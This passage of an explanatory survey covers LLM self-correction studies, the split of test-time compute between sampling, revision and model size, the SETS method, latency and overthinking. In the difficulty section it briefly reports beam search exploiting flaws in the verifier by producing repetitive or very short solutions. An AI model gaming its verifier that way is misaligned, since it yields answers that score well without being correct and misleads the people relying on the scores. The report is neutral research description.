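| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

GPT-4 had 13 fewer right answers after the two rounds. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. In one math example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When it was then prompted to find problems with the answer, it reported a mistake in its calculation.

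That prompt assumes the answer has problems, which probably made accuracy fall further. The researchers also tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo. The best of these asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. Accuracy was 91.0% after both rounds, one fewer correct answer out of 200 than before revision. The wording affected how much accuracy fell, but no prompt improved it.

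### Why revision can hurt a good model

When a model revises its answers, it fixes some wrong ones and spoils some right ones. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by (1 − p)c − ps, so revision raises accuracy only if c is more than p/(1 − p) times s. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are.

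Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and revision spoils 2% of those, or 19 answers. Revision then has to fix 19 of the 50 wrong answers, or 38%, to break even. If it spoils more than about 5% of the right answers, accuracy falls even if it fixes every wrong one.

Reitich also applies this to GPT-4's results on GSM8K. The model's first answers were right on 191 of the 200 questions, leaving only 9 to fix. After one round of revision, 183 were right, so the model had changed at least 8 right answers to wrong ones. The oracle prevented such changes, so its 2-point gain came from exactly 4 fixes.

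More rounds of revision don't remove the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same split between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones to predict accuracy over many rounds. If each round fixes a constant share c of the wrong answers and spoils a constant share s of the right ones, accuracy moves toward c/(c + s) from any starting point. With c at 30% and s at 5%, that is about 86%, so revision helps a model that starts at 60% but lowers the accuracy of one that starts at 95%.

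The same pattern appears outside math. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without long reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they revised them. In about 70% of the cases where the answer got worse, the model had identified an error that didn't exist. Revision lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where fewer of the original answers were right.

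### Debate compared with voting

Several copies of a model can also criticize one another. Huang and colleagues repeated an earlier debate experiment on the full GSM8K test set. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered each question, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds, for a total of nine responses per question. Debate scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response, but a simple vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

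The original debate study compared debate with a vote over only three responses, one per copy. That vote scored 82.5% in the new experiment, which makes debate look slightly better. The researchers therefore ask that any new revision method be compared with voting that uses the same amount of compute. Even with equal numbers of responses, debate has a slight advantage because it uses extra compute for the copies to read one another's answers.

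### Errors planted in the reasoning

Two studies from mid-2025 tested whether models detect errors while they are still writing. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

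With a planted error, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.4% to 89.3%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Gemma 2 27B's from 90.8% to 12.1%. The researchers stress that even models without special training for reasoning sometimes recovered unprompted. In one case, Llama pointed out that it had used an overtime rate of 1.5 when the problem gave 1.2. But planted errors like this contradict the problem statement, which probably makes them easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

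In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error is in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28.4% of its own has a blind spot of 64.5%. That was the average for 14 open models without long reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

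These models can therefore fix many errors that they leave uncorrected in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data rarely shows a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, while the data for reasoning models contains many such corrections.

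Neither result contradicts Huang and colleagues. Every solution in the main tests contained an error, so they measure how often models fix wrong answers, not how often they spoil right ones. "Wait" works well after a known mistake, but in normal use nobody knows where to put it. The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

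### Self-correction in newer models

The claim in the 2023 paper's title is no longer true in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues had five newer models revise their answers without outside information. The largest gains were on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and DeepSeek V3.1's rose from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

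The paper's explanation, that models are poor judges of their own reasoning, is better supported. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. But it spoiled 77% of its right answers and fixed only 12% of its wrong ones, which looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Its accuracy still rose because it had started with eight times as many wrong answers as right ones.

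Stav and colleagues don't compare revision with voting using equal compute. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) combine the two by sampling eight solutions, revising each one four times and then voting. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this scored 81.6% on MATH-500, compared with 79.0% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. But each revision takes three model calls, so the method uses 104 calls where the plain vote uses 8. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.0%. Some of that gain may come from fixing the format of answers that were already right. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that such repairs can look like self-correction in small and medium-sized models.

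Reasoning models revise as they write, but they rarely fix a wrong answer once they have reached it. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked at what these models do after their first candidate answer. Most of the later checks confirmed that answer, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%. This share excludes mistakes the models corrected before reaching a first answer, the kind of correction DeepSeek-R1 did so well in the planted-error test.

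Training can improve a model's ability to judge answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Yuxin Chen, Yu Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models only to classify their own answers as right or wrong, using equal numbers of each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems left that figure almost unchanged. Training to judge also made the models about as good at solving math problems as training to solve did, and the 7-billion-parameter version used only about a quarter as many tokens.

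That larger model judged 69.5% of solutions correctly after the training, only slightly more than the 68.8% it reached when trained to solve problems. Neither is accurate enough to guide revision of a strong model's answers. If 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a judge correctly classifies 70% of both the correct and the wrong answers, it flags 35 wrong answers for revision along with 285 correct ones.

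## Dividing a fixed budget between samples, revisions and model size

A model with a budget of 16 attempts at a problem could write 16 independent answers, write one answer and revise it 15 times, or combine the two. According to *Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning*, Chen treated the best split as mostly an empirical question. It depends on the task and on how well the model can find and correct its own mistakes. *Inference Time Techniques* records a rule of thumb: revise on simple problems, and mix revision with independent attempts on harder ones.

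### Matching the split to the difficulty

The rule comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 MATH problems. Prompting alone didn't make the model good at revising or checking answers, so they fine-tuned models for each job. The revision model was trained on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its training data included no right answers that should be left unchanged, and in use it turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The system therefore uses a verifier to pick the best answer in each chain of revisions, then the best across chains, instead of always returning the last revision.

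To measure difficulty, the researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model was right. With 128 attempts per problem, putting all the attempts in one chain worked best on the easier groups, while a mix of parallel and sequential attempts worked best on the harder ones. Using the best split for each group matched the accuracy of best-of-N, in which a verifier picks from independent samples, with about a quarter of the compute (for example, 64 attempts instead of 256).

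A hypothetical example shows why difficulty could matter. Suppose a fresh attempt at an easy question is right 60% of the time, and revision raises the average over a chain to 75%. Sixteen fresh attempts then include about 10 right answers, and a chain of 16 includes about 12. Either set almost certainly contains a right answer, so the remaining problem is picking one, and the chain makes that easier for an imperfect verifier because it has fewer wrong answers.

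On a hard question, suppose only 20% of fresh attempts start with a workable method, and revision never switches methods. With a workable method, the chance of having found the right answer is 10% after one attempt, 50% after four and 98% after sixteen. If the verifier always recognizes a right answer, the chances of success are:

- **16 separate attempts:** 28% (1 − 0.98¹⁶)
- **4 chains of 4 attempts:** 34% (1 − 0.9⁴)
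- **1 chain of 16 attempts:** 20% (0.2 × 0.98)

The single chain usually gets stuck with a bad method, and the separate attempts rarely have time to finish a good one.

Difficulty also affected whether step-by-step search helped. Snell and colleagues tested beam search, which keeps only the partial solutions that the verifier scores highest. It beat best-of-N on moderately hard problems, but on easy ones its accuracy fell as the budget grew. The search exploited flaws in the verifier, for example by producing repetitive steps that added nothing or solutions only one or two steps long. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems.

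The fourfold saving leaves out the 2,048 samples used to estimate difficulty. Adding them to the 64 attempts gives 2,112, about eight times the 256 that best-of-N needed. Snell and colleagues point out that a system could reuse some of those samples to solve the problem, and they leave finding estimates that need less compute for future work. One of their two ways of sorting problems by difficulty also used the correct answers. The other used the verifier's scores and did about as well, except that some of the benefit in beam search shrank at high budgets.

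*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute. It first calculates how many votes each question in a set with known answers should get, by penalizing compute use and adjusting the penalty until the total fits the budget. It then trains a small network to predict these allocations from features that take little compute to obtain, so a new question doesn't need thousands of samples first.

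Reasoning models are poor at dividing a fixed budget themselves. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models had to share one token budget among exam questions that varied in difficulty and point value. They mostly worked through the questions in the order given, spent heavily on the early ones and ignored the points. When prompted to plan first, they spread the tokens more evenly but still didn't favor the questions worth more points.

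The best split has also shifted as models have learned to reason for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided a total budget among one, two, five or ten independent attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse at the largest budget with ten attempts than with one, because each of the ten had too little compute to get far enough. A better verifier couldn't have closed the gap, since this scoring already assumes perfect selection. Newer models generally gained less from parallel attempts than older ones did.

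### A smaller model with more attempts

The same budget could also pay for a larger model. Snell and colleagues compared their model, using extra inference compute, with one about 14 times larger that answered once. The smaller model costs less to train and less to run, and the comparison lets it spend all of those savings on inference. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the smaller one can use this many times its normal inference compute:

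M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. For M = 14, the smaller model gets about 258 times its normal compute when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22.

The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems and when R was low. The larger one generally did better on the hardest problems, and on harder problems when R was high. A popular service generates many tokens, so its R is likely to be high, which weakens the case for a smaller model. The comparison also favored the smaller model because the larger one got no extra attempts.

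In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) let models of every size take many samples. On GSM8K, small Pythia models did best at low budgets, but their accuracy leveled off and larger ones overtook them. Their fit implies that the best model size grows tenfold when the budget grows about 15-fold. Llemma-7B, a model trained for math, matched Llemma-34B on MATH and GSM8K with about half the compute.

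That last result probably depends on leaving out the verifier's compute. In the compute figures, a solution from the 34B model takes 4.8 times as much as one from the 7B model, which is the ratio of their sizes. But a 34B verifier scored the solutions from both models. Including the verifier would raise the compute for a 7B solution about sixfold and for a 34B solution about twofold, which would more than cancel the smaller model's advantage wherever the method uses a verifier.

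Wu and colleagues also prove that, as votes are added, accuracy converges exponentially fast to a ceiling, which is the share of questions where the model's most probable answer is the right one. A verifier can raise the ceiling by giving right answers more weight, and a search can raise it by making right answers more likely to appear.

Their own tree search, REBASE, scores partial solutions and gives higher-scoring ones more continuations. With weighted voting on 500 MATH problems, Llemma-7B reached 46.8% accuracy using 32 REBASE solutions and 45.5% using 256 ordinary samples. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than ordinary sampling at every budget. REBASE is thus an exception to the poor tree-search results reported by Cinquin and colleagues, though it was tested with weaker models and a different verifier.

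Neither study settles whether a cheap model with extra compute is better value than a strong one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons covered narrow settings and did not measure the trade-off in dollars or across different kinds of task. It also argues that a fair test must count the cost of every model call, including those used to criticize or select answers.

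### Sampling, checking and revising together

Snell and colleagues expected later models to revise and verify without special fine-tuning. Jiefeng Chen, Jie Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, tested a method that relies on this. Xinyun Chen is one of the co-authors, and the paper first appeared in the same month as the lecture. SETS, short for Self-Enhanced Test-Time Scaling, uses one unmodified model throughout:

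1. The model writes several independent answers.
2. It checks each answer by listing the problem's conditions and testing them one at a time.
3. If it judges an answer wrong, it writes a new one with the earlier attempts and checks in its context. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it accepts the answer or reaches a limit.
4. The system takes a vote over the final versions.

One MATH problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro first answered 202020. While checking that this was the smallest, it found that 2220 also worked and corrected its answer.

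The table compares three methods on Gemini 1.5 Pro: SETS with 20 starting answers and up to three rounds of correction, a vote over 100 answers, and one answer revised up to five times. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of output tokens per problem in parentheses.

| Task | Vote over 100 | One revised answer | SETS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trip planning | 49.9 (35,000) | 59.5 (4,200) | 68.5 (48,000) |
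| Meeting planning | 48.8 (56,000) | 54.1 (4,700) | 59.6 (63,000) |
| MATH-500 | 87.8 (47,000) | 87.8 (1,400) | 89.3 (25,000) |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 32.2 (83,000) | 23.3 (5,200) | 33.3 (81,000) |
| LiveBench reasoning puzzles | 52.2 (46,000) | 48.0 (1,500) | 60.7 (30,000) |
| Predicting test outputs for code | 54.3 (17,000) | 74.9 (1,100) | 77.8 (21,000) |

SETS did best on every task, although its lead over voting on AIME was less than one problem out of 60. One revised answer (the middle column) matched or beat voting on four of the six tasks while using 3% to 12% of the tokens. On MATH-500, SETS scored 1.5 points higher than the single revised answer but used 18 times as many tokens.

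These gains seem to conflict with the 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models got worse when they revised their reasoning without outside information. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to improvements in the models, but the tasks differ too. A trip plan has to satisfy a list of explicit conditions, so it is much easier to check than to write. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged one of its trip plans wrong, the judgment was correct 97.5% of the time, and two rounds of revision raised the model's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points.

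Revision again made a strong model less accurate at math. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.8% on MATH-500 before revising its answers, 91.0% after one round of revision and 93.0% after two. Only 15% of the answers it flagged as wrong were actually incorrect. Like GPT-4 in the 2023 study, it had few errors to fix.

### Tokens and waiting time

A method that uses fewer tokens can still take longer. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Zili Wang, Tianyu Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of thought with a vote over shorter ones, using the reasoning model s1.1-32B on MATH-500. To reach about 83% accuracy, the long chain needed roughly 2,500 tokens and the vote roughly 22,000, but the vote finished 1.6 times faster.

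The processor spends most of each step loading the model's weights from memory, and once they are loaded, it can compute the next token for several answers in nearly the same time as for one. A single chain can't take advantage of this because each token depends on the one before. Going from 1 answer to 16 raised accuracy by almost 10 points with almost no extra delay, while going from 16 to 64 added little accuracy and some delay. The advantage depends on spare processing capacity, so a service that already handles many users' requests together would benefit less.

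Adding hardware doesn't speed up a long chain proportionally. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, LV and colleagues, 2025) found that using four GPUs instead of one made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model only 1.7 times faster on average, and made a 1.5-billion-parameter model slower.

### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Some errors occur before the reasoning starts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A model that has misread a picture probably can't recover the missing detail by writing more about it.

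More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed to trigger this effect, and accuracy on some of them fell as models reasoned for longer. The researchers had to design new tasks because accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with longer reasoning, so the results don't show how common the effect is in ordinary use.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found signs of it on existing benchmarks. The researchers repeatedly asked six open reasoning models for an answer at different points in their reasoning. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the reasoning tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below that peak. These figures probably overstate what a system could gain by stopping early, because the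 researchers located the peak afterward from a limited number of noisy measurements, and a live system would have to recognize it without knowing the answer.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that leaves a right answer unchanged from extra reasoning that turns it into a wrong one. Cutting the first kind saves money, but only cutting the second improves accuracy.

### The Bitter Lesson

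*Inference-Time Techniques for LLM Reasoning* ends with Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which it quotes twice. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers should prefer general methods that keep improving as computation grows, namely search and learning, over methods that build in human knowledge.

The evidence for search is mixed. Voting can be applied very widely, but it stops improving once the model's most common answers are clear. Beam search got worse on easy problems when it had more compute to exploit the verifier. Both methods can use any amount of compute, but neither keeps getting more accurate without a better model or verifier. Snell and colleagues got more from the same compute partly by adding a human-designed rule for which method to use on which problems.

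The case for learning is stronger. The SETS paper tests Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with and without its trained long reasoning, at equal token budgets. With a million tokens per problem, long reasoning plus a plain vote beat SETS without long reasoning on all six tasks, by 15 points on trip planning and 1 to 4 points on the others. With 100,000 tokens, SETS without long reasoning was slightly ahead on both planning tasks. The learned ability therefore gave better results when there was enough computation to use it, as we would expect from Sutton's argument. But the hand-designed procedure was still useful, since replacing the plain vote with SETS at the larger budget raised the reasoning model's accuracy on all six tasks, including from 73.4% to 83.8% on meeting planning.
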